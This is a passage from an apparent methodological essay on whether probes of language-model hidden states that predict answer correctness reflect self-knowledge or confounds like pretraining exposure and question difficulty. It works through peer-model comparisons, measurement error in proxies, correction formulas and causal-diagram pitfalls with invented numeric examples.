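When all questions are included, only Gemma's own hidden states have a statistically significant lead, and only on factual questions. Even that lead may have little to do with self-knowledge, because Gemma may just represent questions better. Its hidden states gave the best score in seven of the nine factual comparisons, and at least four of those seven must have been about another model's answers.

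Ashuach and colleagues argue that these totals can hide private information. The models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of questions. A peer's hidden states may indicate whether the peer will succeed, and because the models' results match so often, this also helps predict whether the target will succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them on those where only one model was right.

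There the own-state probe leads in all nine factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034, and every lead is statistically significant. In mathematics it has no consistent lead. The GSM1K figures are erratic, probably because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states contain information about whether it knows a fact that other models' states lack, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be read from any model's states.

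The leads are small. The paper also gives each lead as a share of the gap between the best alternative's AUROC and a perfect 1. Together, the leads and shares imply that the own-state probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements.

### Does testing on disagreements inflate the gap?

When the two models disagree, the peer by definition succeeds where the target fails, and vice versa. A peer probe that relies on signs of the peer's own success will therefore be wrong more often than one without that information. These extra errors could widen the gap even if the target's hidden states contain nothing special.

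In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a target model and a peer model agree on 80. The target's hidden states contain no private information and encode only whether the subject is famous, so the own-state probe gives questions about famous subjects a high score. The peer's hidden states also encode fame, and they weakly encode whether the peer knows the answer. The probe trained on the peer's states raises the score of a fifth of the obscure questions that the peer gets right and lowers the score of a fifth of the famous ones that it gets wrong.

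| Who is right | Questions | High scores, own-state probe | High scores, peer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Only the target | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Only the peer | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Over all 100 questions, the own-state probe gives high scores to 35 of the target's 50 right answers and 15 of its 50 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.70. The peer probe gives high scores to 36 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.72. The faint trace improves prediction, so training favors keeping it.

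The 20 disagreements are ten questions that only the target gets right and ten that only the peer gets right. The own-state probe gives high scores to five of each and gets 0.50. The peer probe gives high scores to four of the first ten and six of the second, and falls to 0.40. The own-state probe now leads by 0.10, although the target has no private information. The real results for Qwen follow the same pattern. The peer probe is slightly ahead on the full set of factual questions and behind on the disagreements.

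Restricting the test to agreements creates the opposite bias. On the 80 invented questions where both models are right or both are wrong, the own-state probe scores 0.75 and the peer probe 0.80. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) made a similar comparison with written explanations instead of probes, replacing a model's explanation of its answer with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations still helped more in predicting its behaviour. Because the two models' answers matched, this advantage can't come from one being right where the other is wrong.

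Ashuach and colleagues deal with part of the problem. They didn't train on disagreements, the questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, because a probe could then predict the target's success perfectly by inverting the peer's. But training on all questions teaches the probe to treat the peer's success as a sign that the target will also succeed, which misleads it when it is tested on disagreements.

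They also consider whether disagreements are just harder questions that favour own-state probes. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the peer probes got much worse while the own-state probes kept an advantage. That answers the objection about hard questions but not this one. In the invented example, the peer probe also falls further (by 0.32, against 0.20 for the own-state probe), even though the target contains no private information.

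The other evidence mildly supports the researchers. The own-state probes also beat the embedding model on factual disagreements, and the embedding model answers no questions, so it has no success of its own to track. However, it may represent fame less well than a language model does, and the own-state probes already had a small lead over it on the full factual sets. The mathematics results show that the bias isn't automatic. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible peer, the best peer probe beat the three smaller models' own-state probes by 0.09 to 0.17 on GSM1K disagreements.

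The bias misleads a peer probe only if the peer's states reveal something about the peer's own success that the target's states don't. So if the bias explains part of the factual gap, at least one of the models has private information about what it knows. How much each model has is still uncertain, and the 0.015 to 0.034 is a poor measure of it.

On factual questions, the gap is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues connect this pattern to the retrieval of stored facts. A trace of the peer's own success should strengthen at similar depths for the same reason, so the depth at which the gap appears doesn't settle its cause.

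A fairer test would train one probe on the peer's hidden states and another on both models' states, then measure how much better the second probe predicts across all the questions. In the invented example the gain would be zero, because the target's states add nothing to the peer's. A positive gain on real data would be evidence that the target's states contain information the peer's lack, but the gain could also arise because the target represents the question in more detail. Using several peers would make that explanation less likely.

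### One model, altered text

Changing the text while keeping the same model avoids differences in quality between models. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in a sentence of the form "This text discusses X and Y", and trained probes on the same model's states to predict whether it would answer the original question correctly.

These probes kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they fell to chance, presumably because the nouns in a word problem carry little information about the calculation. So for factual questions, a probe can get much of its predictive power from the subject alone. As with KEEN, the probe could be picking up the subject's fame or the model's knowledge of the subject.

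Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, made much gentler changes. They trained classifiers to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question, rather than whether the answer was correct. The classifiers could use the model's internal states from the whole conversation. The study compared the original conversation with three altered versions: a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, and the same conversation with an instruction added at the start. Every classifier had to predict what happened in the original conversation.

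Across four models, the classifier that read the original states scored 0.96 to 0.98. It consistently beat the best altered version, but never by more than 0.014. Most of the information these classifiers use therefore doesn't depend on the exact computation that produced the answer.

The lead was often larger on conversations where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. Oldfield and colleagues used the paraphrases only to select these conversations, and every classifier in the comparison was given the original wording. The selection therefore doesn't mislead any of them in the way that disagreements between models can mislead a peer probe.

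## When the confound is measured with error

Holding the question fixed avoids the need to measure fame or difficulty, but many studies of correctness probes instead regress out a proxy, such as page views or difficulty ratings. Any effect of fame or difficulty that the proxy misses remains in the probe's score, where it can be mistaken for information about the model.

How much confounding remains after controlling for the stand-in depends on the stand-in's reliability, λ, which is the share of its variance that comes from the confound rather than error. Suppose log page views equal a subject's true fame plus random error. If fame has a variance of 3 and the error has a variance of 2, then λ is 3/5, or 0.6, and log page views correlate with fame at √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

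### What an imperfect control leaves behind

Suppose a probe's score is correlated with correctness only because the probe responds to fame. If the score has correlation $a$ with true fame, and true fame has correlation $b$ with correctness, then the score has correlation $ab$ with correctness. Controlling for true fame would reduce this correlation to zero.

The researcher has only page views, $M$. Random error multiplies each of fame's correlations by √λ, so page views have a correlation of $a\sqrt{\lambda}$ with the score and $b\sqrt{\lambda}$ with correctness. The formula for a partial correlation then gives

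$$r_{sy \cdot M} = \frac{ab - (a\sqrt{\lambda})(b\sqrt{\lambda})}{\sqrt{(1 - \lambda a^2)(1 - \lambda b^2)}} = \frac{ab\,(1-\lambda)}{\sqrt{(1 - \lambda a^2)(1 - \lambda b^2)}}$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.6$, the raw correlation is 0.42. The last column of the table gives the corresponding AUROC of the residualized score, assuming that half the answers are right and that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

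| Reliability of page views | Partial correlation left | AUROC left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control at all) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A study that reported an AUROC of 0.61 "after controlling for popularity" would look like evidence of self-knowledge, although this probe has none.

Probes that track fame closely are affected most. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) splits the bias in a regression coefficient into the strength of the confound, the quality of the proxy, and how closely the predictor and the proxy are related. If $a$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 in the example, with λ at 0.6, the raw correlation grows by about a third, from 0.42 to 0.57, but the false coefficient on the score more than doubles, from 0.24 to 0.50.

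### More questions make the false finding more certain

A larger test set doesn't remove the partial correlation of 0.13 at λ = 0.8, because it comes from measurement error rather than chance. With 100 questions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.32, and a researcher would find a "significant" effect about 24% of the time. With 1,000 questions, a researcher would find one 98% of the time. With 10,000, the interval is 0.11 to 0.15, which is narrow but centered on the wrong value. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) reaches the same conclusion from causal diagrams: adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confound leaves the path through the confound open, whatever the sample size.

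Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how often this could mislead researchers. In their main example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise with the temperature over 120 simulated summer days, and have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, only reduces it to 0.33. (The formula above gives 0.37 if temperature has a correlation of 0.7 with each.) The false association appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

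They also derived the false positive rates for a range of studies in which the confound fully explains the association. A test at the usual threshold should give a false positive only 5% of the time. The second column gives the confound's true correlation with both the predictor and the outcome.

| Observations | Correlation | False findings, λ = 0.4 | False findings, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
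| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The errors become more common down the table even though the confounding gets weaker. The rates are lower than in the ice cream example, partly because the predictor here is measured as badly as the confound, which makes every association harder to detect.

That assumption produces one of the paper's best-known results, that moderate reliability is worse than very low or very high reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that this pattern depends on tying the two reliabilities together. If only the confound is measured with error, the false correlation falls steadily as the confound's reliability rises. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.6$, it is 0.39, 0.30 and 0.13 at reliabilities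 of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. If the score is always as unreliable as the confound, the false correlation is largest at the middle reliability, with values of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.11.

Zoh and colleagues' version is the relevant one for correctness probes. The precision of a probe's score is unrelated to the precision of page views as a measure of fame, so a better measure of fame always reduces the problem. Zoh and colleagues also suggest that a study may sometimes gain more from spending money on measuring the nuisance variable than on measuring the variable of interest. A probe researcher might learn more from a week of counting names in training text than from a week of improving the probe.

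### A hidden state may measure exposure better than page views do

So far the strength of the probe's connection with fame has been an arbitrary number, but there is reason to expect it to be strong. Training text shapes a model's hidden states, whereas page views record what people looked up on Wikipedia. If the hidden states track how often a subject appeared in training more accurately than page views do, regressing out page views does not remove the part of exposure that page views missed.

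Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, provide the numbers needed to judge this. They counted mentions of people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. From 5,000 randomly sampled entities of each type, they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common. They compared the counts with Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024 and with the models' own popularity judgments. To get these judgments, they asked each model to pick the more popular entity in a very large number of pairs, and combined the answers into one score per entity.

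The table shows rank correlations with the counts, averaged over the five types.

| Entities | Page views | 7B model's judgments | 32B model's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Rarest | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| Most common | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The 32B model's judgments followed exposure more closely than page views did in every row. The 7B model's judgments did so within the rare and common groups, though not overall. (Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Every correlation they report is with exposure, so the figures don't test that.)

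If the counts measure exposure exactly and page views add only random error, λ is the square of their correlation. That gives about 0.57 for all the entities, 0.17 for the most common and 0.01 for the rarest. These figures are rough because they come from rank correlations. The 0.57 is probably too high for an ordinary question set, because leaving out the middle of the range exaggerates a correlation. The 0.01 may be too low, because a missed alias distorts a small count much more than a large one. Exposure also varies less among rare subjects, so a set of obscure questions has less confounding to remove, but a control based on page views may remove almost none of it.

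A rough calculation shows how much confounding could remain. Suppose a probe's score reproduces the 32B model's judgments, which correlate at 0.795 with exposure, and contains nothing else related to correctness. If exposure correlates at 0.6 with correctness (an invented figure), the score's raw correlation with correctness is 0.48. Controlling for page views with λ = 0.57 reduces this to 0.29, all of it due to exposure. Less would remain if the model's judgments share some of the errors in page views, which is plausible because present-day fame affects both.

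The judgments are written answers, not hidden states, and each score combines many comparisons, so a single hidden state may track exposure less well. But it may also contain information that the model's answers don't use, as Merullo and colleagues found when measures taken from hidden states improved their estimates of frequency. Brzezinka's familiarity score helped predict errors even after controlling for log page views, but it may have done so only because it measured exposure more accurately than page views did.

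### A reliable measure of the wrong thing

Averaging over more data reduces random error. A researcher can use ten years of page views instead of one month, or measure the success rate of 5,000 students instead of 50. In *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) distinguish random error from a failure of construct validity, where a variable measures something other than what the researcher wanted to control.

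Measures of human difficulty can be reliable and still be poor measures of difficulty for language models in general. Suppose students' success rates measure human difficulty with a reliability of 0.95, and human difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with difficulty for models. If the aim is to control for difficulty for models, the number to use in the formula is the squared correlation between the success rates and that difficulty, which is 0.95 × 0.7² = 0.47. Measuring human difficulty perfectly would raise it only to 0.49. The same success rates are an excellent measure if the aim is just to control for human difficulty.

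The usual estimates of reliability can therefore be misleading. Splitting page views into odd and even months would probably give a reliability close to 1, because the same subjects stay popular. But that figure measures how consistently people look up a subject. The comparison with training text suggests that page views have a reliability of 0.57 at best as a measure of pretraining frequency.

The mismatch between page views and exposure can also depend on the kind of subject. Among the most common entities in Mozafari and colleagues' study, page views correlated with exposure at 0.70 for places but only 0.16 for artworks. The probe's score and the model's accuracy can also vary with the kind of subject, so the error in page views isn't independent of either. The formula above then no longer applies, and a correction that uses one λ for every question can be wrong for all of them.

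Coarse bins add error even to a perfect measurement. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* treats categorization as an extreme form of measurement error and gives the correlation between a normally distributed variable and the same variable split in two. The correlation is $h/\sqrt{pq}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares above and below the cut and $h$ is the height of the normal curve at the cut. For a split at the median, this is 0.399/0.5 = 0.80, or a reliability of 0.64.

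The same reasoning applies with more bins. In the table, the researcher knows true fame exactly but sorts it into equal groups, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.6$ as before.

| Number of bins | Effective reliability | Partial correlation left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Dividing the confound into tenths, with a separate level for each, therefore loses little information, but reducing it to labels such as "famous" and "obscure" loses a lot. This loss multiplies with the loss from measurement error, so page views with a reliability of 0.57 have an effective reliability of only 0.36 when split at the median.

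### When the bias changes sign

With one confound and random error, the false remainder has the same sign as $ab$, so it makes a probe look better than it is whenever fame raises both the probe's score and the model's accuracy. With more than one confound, it can also make a probe look worse.

An invented example has two confounds, fame and ease (how easy people find the question), with a correlation of 0.6. All the variables have a variance of 1. With the other confound held fixed, correctness rises by 0.2 for each unit of fame and 0.5 for each unit of ease, while the score rises by 0.8 for each unit of fame and falls by 0.2 for each unit of ease. The score has no other connection with correctness, so controlling for both confounds should leave no association between them.

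Nothing in the raw correlations looks odd. The score has positive correlations with fame (0.68), ease (0.28) and correctness (0.28). But the result of the control depends on which confound the researcher measured badly:

- With exact fame and ease measured at λ = 0.5, the partial correlation between the score and correctness is −0.06.
- With exact ease and fame measured at λ = 0.5, it is +0.09.

In the first case, some of the variation in ease among questions about equally famous subjects remains, and it moves the score and correctness in opposite directions. In the second case, variation in fame among equally easy questions remains, and greater fame raises both.

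Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, found the same unpredictability in the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. They added random error to one confounder at a time and re-estimated how strongly a risk factor predicted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Error in diastolic blood pressure made systolic pressure look less dangerous, while error in a comparison of ankle and arm pressure made it look more dangerous. In a third analysis, where the risk factor was the thickness of an artery wall, error in systolic pressure made almost no difference.

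An imperfect control is usually better than none. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) concludes that adjusting for a mismeasured confounder is justified in several realistic settings, as long as the error is unrelated to the other variables. In the single-confound example, controlling for page views with λ = 0.6 reduces the false correlation from 0.42 to 0.23, but the remaining 0.23 is still due to fame.

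### Correcting the correlation

If λ is known, the simplest correction is to undo the weakening before computing the partial correlation. The true correlation between fame and the score is the observed one divided by √λ, and the same holds for correctness. Substituting these gives the disattenuated partial correlation:

$$r_{sy \cdot C} = \frac{\lambda\, r_{sy} - r_{sM}\, r_{yM}}{\sqrt{(\lambda - r_{sM}^2)(\lambda - r_{yM}^2)}}$$

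In the first example, with λ = 0.6, the observed correlations with page views are 0.542 for the score and 0.465 for correctness. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.42 − 0.542 × 0.465 = 0, as it should be.

Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, trace a closely related formula to a 1965 paper by Daniel Kahneman. Other versions correct for error in all three variables. Researchers should be careful which one they copy, because Wetcher-Hendricks (2021), in *Correcting the Correction*, found an algebraic error in a 1969 version. For a probe, correcting for error in the confound is enough, because random error in the score or in the marking of answers weakens a real signal but doesn't create a false one.

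The formula assumes linear relationships, random error and a known λ. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which can estimate λ from the data. The researcher supplies several measurements of the confound, which the model treats as imperfect indicators of one unobserved variable. The more closely the measurements agree, the higher the estimated reliability.

They tested the method on 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Three traits, including extraversion, are thought to be the same in both. In ordinary regressions, each version of a trait still appeared to predict many behaviours independently of the other. The structural equation models showed almost no such independent effects.

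The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed about the problem but not about this solution. In *Problems with “incremental validity”* (Gelman, 2017), he argued that structural equation models often make things worse and that researchers may have to give up some of their goals. Yarkoni replied that he disliked much of what people do with such models, but that modelling the error was still a big improvement on ordinary regression. For probes, Gelman's caution seems warranted. The obvious extra measurements of fame are the length of a Wikipedia article and the number of pages that link to it. These probably correlate with page views partly because all three reflect the interests of Wikipedia's editors and readers. The model would treat this correlation as evidence of accuracy, so its estimate of λ would be too high.

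Correcting for measurement error also requires more data. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with strong confounding, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% probability took about 200 observations when the confound was perfectly measured. It took about 400 at λ = 0.8 and 2,300 at λ = 0.4, so a few hundred obscure questions would not be enough.

### Two measurements with independent errors

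Two measurements of fame can replace the assumption about λ. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ have reliabilities $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and independent errors. Their correlation with each other is then $\sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2}$, and the part of the score's correlation with correctness that runs through fame is

$$ab = \frac{r_{sM_1}\, r_{yM_2}}{r_{M_1 M_2}}$$

The unknown reliabilities cancel in the formula. If they are 0.6 and 0.8 in the first example, the score correlates at 0.542 with $M_1$, correctness correlates at 0.537 with $M_2$, and the two measurements correlate at 0.693 with each other. The formula then gives 0.42, so the confound accounts for the whole raw correlation.

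*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) proves a much more general result that doesn't assume linear relationships. The result requires at least two independent proxies and a rank condition, which roughly means the proxies must respond to all the relevant variation in the confound. With only one proxy, the method can test whether there is any effect but can't estimate its size.

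It is hard to find two measurements whose errors are independent. If shared errors raise the correlation between the measurements from 0.693 to 0.80, the formula attributes only 0.36 to fame and leaves a false 0.06. Page views and mentions in a public text collection are a reasonable pair, because errors in the first come from readers' habits and errors in the second come from the contents of web pages. An estimate of frequency taken from the model's hidden states is a poor choice, since it can share errors with the probe's score.

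The two measurements also have to agree reasonably well. Among rare entities, page views and training counts have a correlation of about 0.10. Dividing by such a small, uncertain number could give almost any answer.

### Adding error in order to remove it

Simulation-extrapolation takes a different route. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, describe the usual procedure:

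1. Choose a value for the variance of the measurement error.
2. Add extra random error to the measurement, with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that variance.
3. Refit the regression 100 times at each level and average the results.
4. Fit a curve through the averages and extend it back to the point where the total error would be zero.

The method needs no algebra and works with any regression, including a logistic one, but its result depends heavily on the curve used to extrapolate. In the first example with λ = 0.6, the score's coefficient is 0.24 with the original page views and rises to 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.33 as more error is added. A quadratic curve fitted to these five values gives 0.14 at zero error. The true coefficient is 0, so the procedure removes less than half of the bias.

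Nab and Groenwold found a similar tendency to correct too little. They added error to the predictor of interest rather than to a confound, and gave each method the correct error variance. The median bias was −19% for simulation-extrapolation and 0.8% for regression calibration.

Regression calibration replaces the flawed measurement with a prediction of the true value. For a confound, the prediction must use both page views and the probe's score. Shrinking page views towards their average changes nothing, because the regression gives them a larger coefficient to compensate. Calibration with both variables is equivalent to correcting the correlations directly in a linear regression, but is only approximate in logistic regression. Both methods assume random error with a known variance. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) notes that one version of simulation-extrapolation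 for confounders also assumes normality.

### A sensitivity curve for one probe

A researcher who can't estimate λ can still report how the result depends on it. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend rerunning the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. In their personality data, the two versions of agreeableness independently predicted drug use only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least 0.92. The estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, which were too low to support the finding.

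Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.40 with correctness over 1,000 questions, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73. Suppose also that log page views have a correlation of 0.50 with the score and 0.40 with correctness. The table shows the results of applying the disattenuation formula to these invented figures.

| Assumed reliability of page views | Corrected partial correlation |
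|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.21 |

An ordinary regression assumes that page views measure fame without error, as in the top row. The curve crosses zero where λ equals $r_{sM}\, r_{yM} / r_{sy}$, or 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.40 = 0.5. Below that, the formula implies that, among equally famous subjects, the probe gives higher scores to wrong answers than to right ones. That would be strange for a probe trained to do the opposite, which suggests that page views are more reliable than that or that their errors aren't random.

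The estimate also has sampling error. Sorjonen and colleagues give the reliability that a confound's measurement would need for the remaining effect to be statistically distinguishable from a false one:

$$\lambda_{\text{required}} = \frac{r_{sM}\, r_{yM}}{\beta_{\text{low}}\,(1 - r_{sM}^2) + r_{sM}\, r_{yM}}$$

Here $\beta_{\text{low}}$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the score's standardized coefficient. In this example the coefficient is 0.27, the lower end is 0.20, and the required reliability is 0.57. Mozafari and colleagues' full sample implies almost exactly that reliability for page views, and their figure is probably too high. The uncorrected partial correlation of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that the score measures anything beyond fame, even though it would be highly significant with 1,000 questions.

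The required reliability covers one confound at a time and treats the two correlations with page views as exact. Zoh and colleagues also warn that results for linear models don't carry over easily to models such as logistic regression. When the result is an AUROC, a researcher can instead simulate the worst case by generating scores and answers that depend only on a true level of fame, adding measurement error to match each assumed λ, and applying the study's own control. After the control, the real probe's AUROC has to exceed the simulated one.

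Before any of this, the researcher can run a simpler check. *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left Than on the Right* (Pei, Pischke and Schwandt, 2019) shows that a noisy confound is a weak control but a better diagnostic when treated as the outcome. For a probe, that means testing whether the score predicts page views. With $a = 0.7$ and λ = 0.6, the correlation is 0.54, which even a test on 50 questions would usually detect. If the score predicts page views, the researcher needs to correct properly for fame. A correlation near zero is reassuring only if page views track exposure among the questions tested, and for obscure subjects they hardly do.

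## Controls that remove the signal they are meant to isolate

Suppose a researcher has solved the measurement problem and knows exactly how often every subject and fact appeared in a model's training text. It is then tempting to reason as follows:

1. Pretraining frequency and difficulty predict which answers are right.
2. The probe's accuracy falls when the researcher regresses them out.
3. Therefore the probe was not reading the model's knowledge.

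Seeing a fact often in pretraining is one of the main reasons a model knows it, so a probe that predicts correctness less well after controlling for frequency isn't necessarily detecting only frequency. Whether it is depends on how frequency, knowledge and the probe's signal are causally related, which a regression can't establish.

### Two diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here "exposure" means pretraining frequency, "knowledge" means that the model has stored the fact and can retrieve it, and "score" is the probe's output. If the probe reads knowledge, the diagram is

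$$\text{exposure} \rightarrow \text{knowledge} \rightarrow \text{right answer}, \qquad \text{knowledge} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

If the probe reads exposure directly, the last arrow starts somewhere else:

$$\text{exposure} \rightarrow \text{knowledge} \rightarrow \text{right answer}, \qquad \text{exposure} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

In both cases, the probe's score predicts correctness because the score and correctness share a cause, a structure Rohrer calls a fork. Psychologists usually control for the shared cause because they want to know whether one variable affects the other. A probe researcher wants to keep the fork in which the model's knowledge affects both the score and whether the answer is right, and remove all the others.

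Controlling for exposure removes all of the probe's correlation with correctness if the probe detects only exposure, and it is then sound to infer that the probe doesn't detect knowledge. But if the probe does detect knowledge, the control removes the variation in knowledge that came from exposure. With linear effects and a correlation of 0.9 between exposure and knowledge, the control removes 81% of the variation in knowledge.

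A fall to zero is therefore much better evidence than a partial fall. If the counts are exact and the effects are linear, a probe that reads knowledge would fall to zero only if exposure completely determined knowledge. In that case, no regression on these data could separate exposure from knowledge.

A partial fall fits either explanation. In the earlier worked example, the score had a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and 0.6 with the confound, the confound had a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, and residualizing the score left 0.25. If the confound is exposure, at least two different probes could produce these figures:

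- **A probe that reads only knowledge.** Knowledge has a correlation of 0.77 with exposure, 0.77 with the score and 0.65 with correctness. Multiplying along the arrows gives 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.6 for exposure and the score, and 0.77 × 0.65 = 0.5 for each of the other two pairs.
- **A probe that reads only the question.** The probe responds to exposure and to how clearly the question is worded, which are unrelated to each other. Clarity has a correlation of 0.5 with the score and 0.4 with correctness. The score's correlation with correctness is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

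Because all three correlations are the same, the remaining 0.25 is also the same. Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, make the general point that very different causal structures can produce identical correlations. They conclude that a variable's correlation with both the predictor and the outcome is not enough reason to control for it.

There is evidence that a probe can detect exposure in a model that knows very little. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Linear probes separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model. Yet the smallest model described only 6 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, compared with 33 for the largest.

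Separating right from wrong answers among the famous athletes was much harder. With at least eight athletes in each group, the AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.67 to 0.82. Each probe was trained to detect either fame or correctness, so the results show that information about fame is available to correctness probes, but not that ordinary correctness probes rely on it.

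### When accuracy survives the control

The opposite inference runs from "the probe still predicts correctness after the control" to "the model has self-knowledge". The probe that reads only the question is a counterexample, because it keeps a correlation of 0.25 without reading anything about the model. The inference needs several premises:

- The researcher has listed every confound. In the example, clarity of wording is missing.
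- The researcher has measured each one accurately.
- The regression allows for curved effects and interactions.
- Neither the controls nor the selection of questions has created the association.
- What remains concerns knowledge and not some other property of the model.

The last premise can fail even when all the others hold. For example, a probe might detect that the model is recalling something, but Cheang and colleagues found that many wrong answers about popular subjects also involve recall.

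Wysocki and colleagues argue that the wrong control can push an estimate in either direction, so a controlled result may overstate a probe's performance as well as understate it.

### Controls that the model produces

When a probe reads only the question, the answer's length, its format and the position of the final answer in the text are determined after the point where the probe reads, and the model's knowledge may influence them. Controlling for any of these can hide a real association or create a false one.

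Controlling for a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect, can remove an association. Suppose that for half its questions, a model is in a "careful" state when it finishes reading. This state makes it reason at length 80% of the time, compared with 20% otherwise. In either state, long reasoning leads to a right answer 80% of the time and short reasoning 40%. A probe that detects the careful state has an AUROC of 0.625. Among attempts with equally long reasoning, its AUROC is 0.50, even though the state it detects helps the model succeed.

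A false association can appear when the control is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Suppose 50 of 100 questions ask for an explanation, and the model knows the answer to half of those and half of the rest. It writes a long answer if the question asks for an explanation or if it doesn't know the answer, and a short one otherwise. A probe that detects only the request for an explanation has an AUROC of 0.50.

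| Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long, explanation requested | 25 | 25 |
| Long, no request | 0 | 25 |
| Short, no request | 25 | 0 |

Among the long answers, the probe's AUROC is 0.75, because whether someone asked for an explanation predicts correctness in this group. If nobody asked, the answer is long only because the model didn't know. Regressing length out of the score has a weaker effect of the same kind, giving an AUROC of 0.625.

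Dropping some of the answers can have the same effect. On the earlier 50 famous and 50 obscure questions, a probe that uses only fame has an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose the model refuses the 40 obscure questions it can't answer, and the researcher drops the refusals. That leaves 40 right and 10 wrong answers about famous subjects and 10 right answers about obscure ones. Fame's AUROC falls to 0.40, so fame looks like a minor confound that predicts wrong answers rather than right ones. Refusals can make up much of a dataset, as Llama's did in Kazei's PopQA test.

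Rohrer's rule of thumb is to avoid controlling for anything the supposed cause influences. For a probe that reads the end of the question, this rules out controlling for anything the model writes, but it doesn't rule out controlling for anything in the prompt.

The rule is less clear for a probe applied at the end of a chain of reasoning. The length of the reasoning is fixed by then, but it may still be an effect of knowledge encoded in the model at the start, so controlling for length could remove some of the signal. Similarly, in Rohrer's example, controlling for adult chess performance removes some of the variation in intelligence because intelligence affects chess performance.

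Controlling for the model's confidence in its own tokens raises the same problem. Suppose token confidence and the probe's score are both noisy measures of knowledge. Each has a correlation of 0.7 with knowledge, and knowledge has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness. Controlling for token confidence then reduces the score's correlation with correctness from 0.42 to 0.27, even though knowledge is the only thing the probe measures. The control is a fair test of whether the probe is worth adding to a system that already uses token confidence, but it doesn't work well for finding out what the probe measures.

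Wysocki and colleagues recommend drawing every plausible causal diagram before choosing controls, justifying each control, and reporting results with and without controls. If the diagrams call for different controls, the researcher can report a result for each set. For a correctness probe, that would mean reporting the AUROC without controls, with controls for features such as prompt length and subject, and with exposure added to those controls. Only adding exposure risks removing the signal that reflects knowledge the model gained from exposure.

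### A model that counts its own training examples

If a model kept an accurate count of how often it trained on each subject and output that count as its confidence, users would find it helpful. The count would also be information about the model's history that nobody could get from the wording of the question.

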